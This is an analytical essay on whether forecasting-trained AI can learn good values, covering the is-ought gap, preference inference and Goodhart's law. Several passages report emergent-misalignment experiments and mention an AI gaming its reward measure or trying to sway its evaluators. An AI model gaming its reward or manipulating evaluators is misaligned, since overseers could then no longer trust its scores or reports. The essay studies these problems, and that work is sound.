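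*Can AI do philosophy?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, discusses a version of this idea called "the Carl plan". Developers find out which ways of reasoning do best on questions with checkable answers, then apply them to questions whose answers can't be checked. The researcher Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI to give advanced advice in fields that people now treat as matters of subjective judgement, including history, philosophy and forecasting.

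Good reasoning about values may differ from good reasoning about forecasts, a worry also raised in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter. Good forecasters start by asking how often similar things have happened. In 1970 that habit would have helped an AI predict that a town wouldn't install wheelchair ramps, since few towns had them. But it would have badly misled an AI deciding whether the town *should* install them. One participant in the discussion suggests also testing the AI on philosophical cases where people are confident of the answer. Another replies that people should ask whether the AI's basic norms of reasoning are plausible in themselves, and not just whether they reproduce approved answers.

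### What might carry over

Suppose the town asks a forecasting-trained AI whether to close the main street. The AI might point out that traffic will move to the road past the primary school. It might notice that the estimate of four avoided injuries comes from one unusual year. It might also find that a resident opposes the closure only because she thinks an ambulance couldn't reach her mother, when the plan lets ambulances through. All of this would improve the town's decision, and an AI could plausibly learn to do it by forecasting, but it wouldn't have learned from its forecasting scores how much an avoided injury is worth.

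Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, is harder to classify. A well-calibrated AI's sense of its own limits could stop it from being dogmatic about ethics. But a model can improve its calibration crudely, by learning that it is usually overconfident and lowering every probability. This would help on any factual test where it had been overconfident, but it would do harm if it also left the model only 60% sure that torturing people for fun is wrong.

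A defender of the plan can reply that the AI doesn't have to learn ethics from forecasting, because it already knows a good deal about ethics. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models form distinct internal representations of five kinds of moral concern just from learning to predict text. Later training rearranged these representations but didn't create them. So forecasting might only need to teach the model to use its moral knowledge more carefully. This makes it more plausible that forecasting skill carries over to value questions, but the model also learned many bad moral views from the same text, and scoring its forecasts doesn't favour the good ones.

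### From news questions to exam questions

The best evidence that forecasting skill transfers at all comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). Chandak, Goel and colleagues used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these questions and 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. For each news question, the model gave its best guess and a probability q that the guess was right. A correct guess scored 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scored −q².

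Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. If a guess has a chance c of being right, the model's expected score is highest when it reports q = c, and that score is c². On a hard question where the best guess has a 20% chance, the expected score is only 0.04, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the 20% guess to 0.24. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Reporting q = c still gave the highest expected reward, because the extra point doesn't depend on q.

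On 302 test questions from later months, the trained model got a better probability score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. The trained model also became better calibrated on three tests that have nothing to do with the future, even though it had no news articles to consult: SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which resemble difficult exams.

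An earlier workshop abstract of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* said that the training "reduces hallucinations", meaning confident false statements, as measured on SimpleQA. The full paper claims more cautiously that the model's probabilities are more reliable, so a developer can use them to withhold doubtful answers, for example by replacing any answer whose probability is below 10% with "I do not know". The reward encouraged the model to guess, so much of the benefit depends on someone adding such a rule.

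The skill does carry over from one subject to another here, but every question has a factual answer. SimpleQA, like the news questions, has an answer key, and the model's probability is its chance of matching that key. There is no such key if the town asks whether an avoided injury is worth more than 100,000 euros.

Transfer is inconsistent even between factual subjects. *FutureOmni* (2026) reports that training models to forecast from video and sound improved their reasoning about the order and timing of events more than training on a similar number of ordinary video captions did. But *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which tried to estimate a model's confidence from its internal activity in factual recall, logic and mathematics, found that a method fitted to one domain didn't reliably improve calibration in another. This counts against the idea that models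 have a single, general sense of how confident to be, though the experiment didn't involve forecasting training.

Logical consistency would also be useful in ethics. Chandak and colleagues gave the model sets of related questions about events up to 2028 and measured how inconsistent its probabilities were. One measure was based on how much a trader could earn by exploiting the inconsistencies. Violations on that measure fell by 15% overall in the detailed results, although the main text gives the figure as 44%. The model became much better at making the probability of "A and B" fit the probabilities of A and of B, but 46% worse at making the probabilities that something will and won't happen add up to 100%. An adviser with that fault might be 70% sure that the town should close the street and 50% sure that it shouldn't.

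People who can't check an adviser's answer have to judge it by the reasons given. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* warns that the reasoning a forecasting model writes down may not reflect the evidence behind its forecast. This may not matter much for a forecast as long as the score is good, but people given a recommendation about values would be judging the AI by an argument that may have played little part in its answer.

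### Moral judgement before and after training

Nobody seems to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 that measures a model's moral judgement before and after forecasting training, so the hope that such training improves moral judgement is untested.

The closest experiment trained a model on moral argument rather than real-world outcomes. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, compared them in pairs, and earned reward for the ones it judged better. The researchers expected that learning to argue well would help it judge well.

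| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places, in ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and used "must" and "should" much more often, but its judgement was no better. The reward came from the model's own ratings of its arguments, which outcome-grounded training avoids, so training on forecasting might work better. The experiment still shows that a town shouldn't take firmer and more consistent advice as a sign of sounder values.

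Other experiments show that narrow training can greatly change a model's values. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it with other material, including bad medical advice and examples of cheating to earn reward, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a large Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

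Betley's group also trained a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, most of the broader misalignment disappeared. Both models had learned to write insecure code, so their values apparently changed because of what the examples implied about the intentions behind the code, and the skill itself made little difference. The spread of bad lessons is therefore weak evidence that learning to forecast would improve a model's values.

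Researchers disagree about the mechanism, and their explanations have different implications for forecasting. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues that the training strengthens a kind of character the model already contains. Suppressing the relevant internal pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untrained copy raised them to as much as 45.4%. If this is right, the effect of forecasting training on a model's values would depend largely on what sort of character thousands of forecasting questions suggest. It might be a careful analyst who admits mistakes, or a bookmaker who earns the same scores but doesn't mind who gets hurt as long as the odds are right.

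*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. In that case, long training on forecasting could do some damage even if the questions were harmless. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) regards the cause as unsettled and reports that misalignment scores shift substantially when different judges mark the same answers. The effect also varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the narrow training.

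None of these experiments rewarded accurate forecasts. Some researchers also object that training on one narrow kind of data is unrealistic, because developers would mix it with ordinary material. The experiments give developers good reason to check a forecasting model's values after training, though little evidence that the values will have improved.

### Marking without an answer key

A developer would probably check for improvement by comparing the AI's moral judgements with people's, which favours an AI that copies people's mistakes over one that is right. Similarly, the "clairvoyant" model in Evans and colleagues' experiment did badly at predicting what volunteers would say.

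More data about people won't necessarily help. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses the difficulty of learning people's values from their behaviour when the behaviour also contains mistakes. A man who runs across the main street every morning instead of walking to the crossing may value the saved minute more than his safety, or he may value safety but underestimate the danger. He could also be trying to get hit by a car and failing every time. This last explanation is absurd, but it fits his behaviour, and the paper cites a proof that preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule out such possibilities. Learning values from behaviour therefore also requires assumptions about which mistakes people make.

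One proposal is to align an AI with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. This makes part of the problem easier to check. If a town's standard requires an AI adviser to say who would lose from a closure, residents can see whether it did. They would still have to judge whether the standard was good.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) doubts that there is always a correct answer to check against. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sees much philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. To decide whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, for instance, people have to extend moral practices that don't clearly cover the case. There may be several ways to do so, and people may care about following their own way even if it isn't objectively right. Teaching an AI to do this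 could be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it science. If so, a forecaster that had mastered every factual subject might still do ethics in a way that people would reject on reflection.

Carlsmith expects advanced AI to become capable of philosophy that people would endorse, more or less by default. He worries more about whether it will be disposed to do that kind of philosophy. Forecasting scores can't show this disposition, because a model may understand a moral argument perfectly and give it no weight. Carlsmith thinks an AI that is unsure can often just ask people. But it may know that their answer will reverse depending on how it asks the question. It then has to decide which way of asking is fair before it can use their answer.

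Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, raises a further problem in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He compares philosophy to a machine that may keep revising its answer and gives no signal when it has finished. A developer could train an AI to imitate the machine, but she couldn't tell whether the imitation would reach the same answers unless she already understood how the machine worked. A commenter suggested building a series of better models and checking them against each other and against human reasoning the models hadn't seen. If they kept agreeing, people could become more confident in them. Dai replied that the models might all fail on a whole class of problems that nobody had thought to test. He is right that agreement can't rule this out, but the commenter's method could still expose many bad models, which would help a developer choose among them.

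### An experiment that would tell

A developer could already test much of the hope that forecasting skill carries over to value questions. She would train some copies of a model on forecasting questions and train control copies on the same questions with the outcomes shuffled. The control copies would get as much practice and read as much news, but learn nothing about prediction beyond how often each answer comes up. Comparing the two groups would show whether any change came from learning to forecast or from training of that length in general. Chandak and colleagues' final training run took about 1,000 hours of H100 processor time, so a large laboratory could easily repeat it several times.

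Before and after training, every copy of the model would answer the same new set of practical dilemmas. Some would contain a planted mistake, like the resident's belief about ambulances, with the correction appearing only in an attached document. Others would have a side effect that the model could find only by combining two documents. Because the researchers would have planted the mistakes and side effects themselves, they could grade these answers without asking for anyone's moral opinion. They would need roughly 1,500 such dilemmas to reliably detect a rise in the score from 60% to 65%. They could also describe each dispute twice, once from each side, and count how often the model agreed with both sides.

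If the forecasting copies did clearly better than the controls on these tests, skills learned from outcomes would have carried over to the factual part of value questions. If they only gave lower probabilities on every question, or sounded more decisive, the case that forecasting skill carries over would look much weaker.

In a final group of dilemmas, the researchers would state every relevant fact and ask only about ends, such as how much income a town should give up to prevent one injury. They would look for changes in the answers and check that the model hadn't just become less coherent or more inclined to refuse. They could then give pairs of answers to a panel that had a week to study them and didn't know which copy wrote which. Suppose the forecasting copies moved from 150,000 euros per injury to 50,000, the controls stayed at 150,000, and most of the panel preferred the lower figure.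 Forecasting training would then have brought the model closer to the panel's values, but someone who thought the panel was wrong about injuries would say the training had made the model worse.

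## The case that no record of outcomes can settle what is good

Suppose the panel in that experiment studies the injury records for another week and still prefers 50,000 euros per injury. Someone who thinks the right figure is 150,000 can accept every number in the records and still say the panel is wrong. Many philosophers, following David Hume, think more records would never force either side to change its figure, because facts alone don't entail what anyone ought to do. If they are right, an AI has to get at least some of its values from somewhere other than outcomes.

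### Hume's question and Moore's

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality begin by describing God or human affairs and then, without warning, start saying what people ought to do. "Ought", he wrote, "expresses some new relation or affirmation", so the writer owes the reader a reason for the change. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* quotes his claim that noticing this would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality". Historians disagree about whether Hume believed that nobody could supply the reason or was only asking for it. The modern is–ought gap is the stronger claim that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be, meaning that the premises could all be true and the conclusion still false.

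G. E. Moore's open question argument, from 1903, is a test for definitions of "good". If "good" simply meant "raises life satisfaction", the bridge premise would be true by definition. But then the question "This raises life satisfaction, but is it good?" would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. The woman who took a job abroad for her sister's sake could ask it seriously, and she preferred the less satisfying life. Moore thought every definition of "good" in natural terms would fail this test.

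Writers on AI often merge the two arguments. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018), for example, applies Moore's phrase "naturalistic fallacy" to arguments that move from "is" to "ought". The distinction matters because Moore's argument is easier to resist. Before chemists had analysed water, people could sensibly ask whether it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and it was. An open question may show that two expressions differ in meaning, but they could still refer to the same thing. Goodness could therefore turn out to be a natural property even if we couldn't learn this from the meaning of "good".

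Such a discovery wouldn't close Hume's gap. A chemist who knows only that a glass contains H₂O can't deduce that it contains water until she also knows that water is H₂O. Likewise, townspeople who know that a closure will raise life satisfaction can't deduce that the closure is good without the bridge premise that goodness is life satisfaction.

### What the logicians have proved

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior seemed to refute Hume in two lines. Charles Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, a book by the philosopher Gillian Russell, presents the argument like this:

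- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The inference is valid, because an "either–or" statement is true whenever one half of it is. If the conclusion counts as a moral claim, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". If it doesn't, he can use it as a factual premise, add the premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and validly conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, some valid argument goes from factual premises to a moral conclusion.

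Nobody learns anything about New Zealanders from this, and Pigden's 1989 repair explains why. The first argument would still be valid if "ought to be shot" were replaced with "are hedgehogs", so its validity doesn't depend on the moral words. Pigden proved that the same is true whenever a moral term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises. His proof requires "ought" to be an ordinary word and not a logical word like "not" or "all". Gerhard Schurz later proved a similar result for systems in which "ought" is a logical word.

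Russell (2022), in *How to prove Hume's Law*, uses a test, rather than a list of moral words, to tell normative sentences from descriptive ones. She describes a set of possible worlds, some of which count as "superb". "The town ought to close the street" is true if the street closes in every superb world. She then changes only which worlds are superb. A sentence is normative if this change can turn it from true to false, and descriptive if it never can. The same test applies to a set of premises taken together.

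Her theorem is that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless, whenever the premises hold, the conclusion stays true however one changes which worlds are superb. To prove this, suppose the premises are true and some change in which worlds are superb would make the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they remain true after the change. They would then be true while the conclusion is false, so they don't entail it.

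Prior's first argument falls under the exception because, if tea-drinking is common in England, his "either–or" sentence is true whichever worlds are superb. His second argument doesn't start from purely descriptive premises, because when tea-drinking is not common, a change in which worlds are superb can make the "either–or" sentence false.

The exception also allows a more useful kind of argument. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". By that principle, the town isn't obliged to prevent every injury on the main street if no possible plan would do so. An AI trained on outcomes might therefore learn facts that rule out some of the town's supposed duties. This kind of argument won't help the town decide whether to close the street, because the town can either close it or leave it open.

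A model with two worlds is enough to show this. In the first, the street closes, four fewer people are injured each year and shops lose 400,000 euros. In the second, the street stays open and nothing changes. The town ought to close the street if only the first world is superb, and ought not to close it if only the second is. The forecast of what closure would do is the same in both cases, as it was for the two advisers.

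Pigden warns against reading too much into these proofs. Russell derives Hume's barrier from a general theorem that also yields several others. For example, statements about the past don't entail substantive statements about the future, and statements about particular things don't entail substantive universal ones. Nobody concludes from this that claims about the future can't be true or false, so the theorem doesn't support the view that value claims only express feelings. It also leaves open whether people can know what is good, since people forecast the future even though statements about the past don't entail their forecasts.

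### The premise inside the reward

A developer who trains an AI on outcomes has to choose which outcomes to reward or forecast. If she then treats the AI's output as a recommendation, her choice commits her to a bridge premise, whether or not she writes it down.

| Target | What a perfect forecast could establish | Bridge premise | Who might reject the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare measure | Closure would raise total life satisfaction more than leaving the street open | The town ought to do whatever raises total life satisfaction most | A resident who thinks children have a right to cross safely, whatever the total |
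| Later verdict | An evaluator will approve of the closure in ten years | The town ought to do whatever the evaluator will later approve | A reformer who expects the evaluator to share the prejudices of the time |
| Ideal verdict | Residents would endorse closure if they were fully informed and had reflected well | The town ought to do whatever its residents would endorse under those conditions | Someone who thinks the interests of animals count even if ideal residents wouldn't care about them |

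No one in the last column needs to dispute a forecast. Futarchy also has a bridge premise, that the government ought to do whatever raises the measure its legislature has adopted, but Hanson states it explicitly.

The premise about ideal verdicts looks the hardest to reject, partly because "reflecting well" is ambiguous. If it means reflecting in whatever way leads to the right answer, the premise holds, but the developer can't identify good reflection without already knowing what is right. If it means something she can check, such as spending a month on the question and hearing both sides, people can reflect well and still be wrong.

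Training can't show that the premise is mistaken, because the training software uses that premise to decide what counts as success. If one developer rewards life satisfaction and another rewards healthy years, each AI may get better at its own task. Judging which developer chose the better target requires a third standard, which the town's records don't contain.

The Moral Machine website collected more than 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars, such as whether to save a passenger or a pedestrian. One research group treated the answers as votes and used an election method to find the option with the most points. Kim and colleagues point out that concluding a car ought to choose the winning option requires an unstated premise, that "the option with the highest points is the right thing to do". They doubt this premise, noting that a convention in Pennsylvania voted by 77 to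 45 to deny Black men the vote.

Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, makes the argument more generally in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He considers three ways for a developer to avoid stating moral principles. A developer who trains an AI to imitate a moral expert has to decide who the expert is. One who extracts values from the behaviour of large numbers of people has to decide whether to include sociopaths. One who lets many artificial agents compete and keeps the most moral ones needs a test of which are most moral. Gabriel concludes that inference from human data can't solve the problem by itself, because people can be mistaken in what they do and believe.

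He also suggests that the training method may favour some moral theories. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward over time, much as a utilitarian tries to maximise total happiness. It is less clear how to make such a system respect rights, which many philosophers regard as limits on what anyone may do for the sake of a larger total. This matters especially for outcome-grounded training. If the council promised shopkeepers a vote on the closure and then broke its promise, an AI rewarded according to next year's injuries and income would treat the broken promise as harmless unless it affected either figure. A developer could add a penalty for broken promises, but she would have to decide that they matter and how much.

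### Too little in the data, or the wrong kind of thing?

In *The Specification Trap* (2026, first published in December 2025), Spizzirri argues that descriptive data are not enough to determine norms. A person who picks option A over option B may be acting on a deep ethical commitment, a whim or a wish to fit in. She may also have misunderstood the options or want to influence how the AI behaves in future. The record of her choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri claims that no amount of further behavioural data would resolve the ambiguity.

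That seems too strong for most of his examples. A researcher could explain the options again to see whether she had misunderstood them, or ask her a month later to see whether her choice was a whim. More data might well show that her choice expresses a deep commitment. But they wouldn't show whether the commitment is good, and Spizzirri's argument is stronger on that point.

One response is to assume that each person has a utility function and to use the data only to estimate it. Spizzirri replies that this moves the gap between data and values into the assumption. He relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no correct number of euros per injury to find in the data. A developer can avoid putting everything on one scale by keeping a list of options, each better than every other in some respect, but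 the town still has to pick one. Berlin's view is controversial, and people who hold it still choose between street plans.

Spizzirri limits his conclusion to specifications of value that stop changing. Retraining an AI on each year's new verdicts doesn't satisfy him, because between updates the AI still optimises "a fresher dead snapshot". He would prefer a system that develops its values, and even its moral concepts, through continuing interaction with people. But a child who grows up among thieves also develops values this way, so someone has to judge which upbringing is good. Spizzirri himself makes the same objection to philosophers who want to give an AI a procedure for constructing moral truths.

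### A pedestrian who wants to be hit

The same behaviour can fit many different values. If a man dashes across the main street every morning, his behaviour fits even the absurd idea that he is trying to get hit and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this claim precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an AI that already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so it would get a perfect score for predicting her behaviour. It only has to work out what she wants.

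To do this, it has to split her behaviour, π, into two parts. The reward function R represents how much she wants each thing. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and includes all her biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) = π.

Take a pedestrian who waits when a car is coming and walks when the road is clear. At least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | Reward when a car is coming | Reward when the road is clear | How she chooses |
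|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants to cross safely | wait 1, walk −1 | wait −1, walk 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfectly irrational, wants the opposite | wait −1, walk 1 | wait 1, walk −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 for both | 0 for both | Follows a fixed habit |

The second explanation comes from a trick that works for anybody. For any planner p, define its opposite, −p, as the planner that treats each reward function the way p would treat the negative of it: −p(R) = p(−R). Then

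−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

So for every explanation of her behaviour, there is another in which she wants exactly the opposite. This is true even if p contains ordinary human biases. Watching her on other streets wouldn't help, because the AI already knows what she would do there.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The mirror image needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. The explanation in which she wants nothing is close to the simplest possible, because it contains little besides her behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce. A realistic account is probably much longer, because it would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for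 chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An AI that preferred simple explanations might therefore reject the realistic one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last step but don't prove it. Their results about simplicity also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single character. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this looks like a small loophole, because the inventor would already have to know the true explanation to design such a language.

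Nobody believes the mirror image, and an assistant that did would push the pedestrian in front of cars. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge what others want and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation alone. Even the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the mirror image.

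Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem, but the assumption that people tend to get what they want seems closer to psychology than to ethics. Even if an AI found the pedestrian's true reward function, that function would describe only what she wants. Concluding that she ought to have it would require a further premise. A developer who forecasts people's verdicts doesn't have to infer wants from behaviour, because the verdicts are her target, but she still needs a premise that links verdicts to what is good.

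### Learning without entailment

A defender of outcome-grounded training can accept this logic and reply that people learn hardly anything by entailment. Past traffic records don't entail how many people will be injured next year, yet forecasters make good predictions. An AI might likewise learn about value by induction.

The comparison helps, but forecasting and judging value differ in what the AI can practise on. When it learns to forecast injuries, it can study the records up to 2024, predict the 2025 count and check it against the actual count. To practise judging value in the same way, it would need cases that pair the facts with the right answer about what to do. Injury counts don't include such answers. Evaluators' rulings supply them if the evaluators are usually right, but that assumption is again a bridge premise.

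Sinhababu (2024), in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, proposes a method that needs no moral answers to start with. Researchers would identify a process by which people form beliefs, such as visual perception or wishful thinking, and measure how often it produces true beliefs on nonmoral questions. If a process is right 90% of the time on those questions, that is evidence that the moral beliefs it produces are usually right too. This would give philosophical support to the hope that forecasting skill carries over to value questions.

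Sinhababu uses the example of Galileo's telescope to argue that a process's reliability on one subject is evidence of its reliability on another. In 1676 Ole Rømer trusted telescopic observations of one of Jupiter's moons, centuries before a spacecraft could check them, and used them to estimate the speed of light to within 30%. A sceptic could have objected that the telescope's success with distant ships was no evidence about distant moons. Unreliability carries over too. If wishful thinking misleads a man about sport, investments and love, he shouldn't trust it when it leads him to believe that a future society will revive his frozen head.

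His method can also expose a bad process without any outside check. If one way of thinking leads 60 people to believe the town ought to close the street and 40 to believe it ought not to, it has led at least 40 of them to a false belief, whichever side is right.

This test is a problem for the hope that skill at forecasting carries over to judging what is good. The two advisers forecast in the same way and equally well, yet give opposite recommendations. The process that produces their recommendations is therefore right at most half the time on this question, despite its excellent record of predicting injuries. Sinhababu could answer that a separate process, such as upbringing or gut feeling, determined how much weight each adviser gives an injury, and that researchers should test that process by itself. But that process may produce few other beliefs that researchers could check. A telescope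 works on moons because light from a moon behaves like light from a ship, and nobody knows whether anything similar connects being a good forecaster to giving an injury the right weight.

The proposal does preserve part of the case for outcomes. If the second adviser owns a shop on the main street and set his price by wishful thinking, the poor record of wishful thinking elsewhere is a good reason to distrust his price, even if no one knows the right one. Outcomes could discredit many value judgements in this way, but they would be less help in choosing between two prices that both came from careful thought.

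### If goodness is a natural fact

Moral naturalists go further and hold that facts about value are natural facts, which people can investigate as they investigate facts about health. Doctors can't define health as a particular blood pressure, and they disagree about borderline cases, but they have learned a great deal about health from outcomes. Richard Boyd argued in 1988 that goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. On his view, researchers could study which ways of living sustain these goods together.

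History may already contain some of the feedback an AI would need. In a 1986 article, Peter Railton suggested that neglecting a group's interests tends to create discontent, which pushes a society towards arrangements that take the group into account. An AI could learn from many such episodes, but it would learn least about groups that can't make trouble, including young children, animals and people who haven't been born.

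If naturalism is true, outcome-grounded training could teach an AI what is good, provided the developer rewards or forecasts the right natural property, but she would still need to find out which property that is. Spizzirri replies to philosophers who believe in objective moral facts that, even if the facts exist, the developer needs some way to tell when the AI has found them. Chemists could discover what water is because they started with samples that everyone called water. A naturalist can likewise start with cases people agree on, such as that rescuing a drowning child is good and torturing a cat for fun is bad. These cases rule out many bad theories, but a theory that values an avoided injury at 50,000 euros can fit all of them as well as one that values it at 150,000.

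Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised another difficulty in 1991. In one version of their example, one society's use of "ought" tracks total welfare, while another's tracks respect for rights. The two societies seem to disagree with each other. But if "ought" simply named whatever property guides its use, as "water" names whatever is in the samples, they would be talking about different things and both could be right. Naturalists have answers to this, but collecting more data about either society can't settle the matter.

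### Experience and upbringing

People do learn about value from experience. A boy pulls his sister's hair, sees her cry and feels bad about it. The woman who went abroad might have come home convinced that no salary was worth five lonely years. If outcomes can teach people about value, it seems arbitrary to say they can't teach an AI.

But his sister's crying already upsets the boy, so part of the judgment is his own. An AI's developer decides whether a cry raises or lowers the reward. Children also learn by copying, and an AI can do the same, but what it learns depends on whom it copies. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They point out that it would have learned to jostle people if its designers had trained it on a crowded New York street.

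The moral ideas a language model picks up from text may give it something like the boy's starting point. Outcomes could then improve its judgement much as experience improves a decent person's, by showing it who gets hurt and how badly. This is probably the most realistic hope for outcome-grounded training. It depends on the model already having roughly good values, since a cruel model could use the same lessons to hurt people more efficiently.

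### Stating the premise openly

A developer can also accept Hume's point and supply the bridge premise. Every argument relies on some premises it doesn't prove, and some premises about value are about as secure as anything people believe. If the town adopts the rule that it ought to prevent serious injuries whenever it can do so at almost no cost, accurate forecasts will settle many of its decisions. The rule doesn't follow from the injury records, but few people would object to it for that reason.

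The value premise has to be fairly specific. Kim and colleagues conclude that "machines ought to have our values" defeats itself, because the values people observe in others include bad ones as well as good, and people don't want to have all of them themselves. For example, most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. Gabriel recommends looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, instead of searching for the one true moral theory. His approach still needs a value premise, because fairness is a value, but more people may share it.

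Outcome-grounded training can be useful without teaching an AI what is good, provided the value premise behind it is stated openly. Whoever sets the target makes the value judgement, and residents who know the target can dispute it. The results can also lead people to revise the target. Suppose the town adopts total life satisfaction as its standard, and the AI correctly forecasts that the total would rise if the town moved a bus stop away from a home for six disabled residents to a spot that suits hundreds of commuters. The councillors are appalled and add a rule protecting people who have no other way to travel. They learned from the forecast about a consequence of their standard that they hadn't considered, but they still had to judge whether it was acceptable, and another council could read the same forecast and move the stop.

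## Does a welfare measure or a verdict survive being optimised?

Suppose everyone in the town agrees that the town should do whatever most improves residents' welfare. The council's welfare measure, W, has tracked welfare well across every street plan the town has tried, and so have its evaluators' verdicts. The council now asks an AI to draw up a thousand new plans and adopts the one with the highest forecast W. But the council trusts W because of how it performed on ordinary plans, and the top plan out of a thousand is unlikely to be ordinary.

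The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A verdict can fail in the same way once people choose plans for their ability to get a favourable one.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

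| Variant | What goes wrong | With a welfare measure | With an evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | Of 50 streets closed on trial, the one where injuries fell furthest probably also had a lucky year | The plan with the most votes from a panel of five probably also drew a friendly panel |
| Extremal | The top scores lie outside the range where score and goal went together | Shop income goes with welfare in ordinary towns, but the top plan turns the street into an all-night outlet centre | Evaluators judge ordinary plans well, but the top plan runs to 900 pages and resembles nothing they have seen |
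| Causal | The town's own action changes the score without changing the goal | Injury counts come from the town's clinic, so closing the clinic lowers the count | Evaluators like streets with busy cafés, which tend to be safe, so the town subsidises cafés and leaves the traffic alone |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims works on the score | Shopkeepers who oppose closure book sales through another branch, so that the loss looks bigger | A paving firm that wants the contract writes the injury report that evaluators read |

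Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional errors as unavoidable, because every inexact measure has them. A failure is causal when the council's own action produces it, such as closing the clinic, perhaps only to save money, and adversarial when others work against the council, as the shopkeepers and the paving firm do. An AI rewarded for raising W could also be an adversary, like the assistant that attaches a step counter to a paint shaker, and an AI rewarded according to evaluators' verdicts could try to change their minds.

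Optimisation also makes a measure's existing flaws matter more. A formula that leaves out sleep does little harm if no plan affects sleep. But when the council searches a thousand plans for the highest W, it will tend to find plans that reduce sleep to increase something the formula includes.

### What a score of 3 is worth

Take a plan's score to be its true value plus an error. Choose units so that true values average 0 and have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 1. Suppose that errors also average 0, that values and errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and that neither depends on the other. A plan with score m then has an expected true value of

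m × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true values (the square of their standard deviation) and E is the variance of the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a proof.

If the errors have the same variance as the true values, a plan that scores 3 has an expected true value of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. If the errors have four times that variance, the expected true value is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

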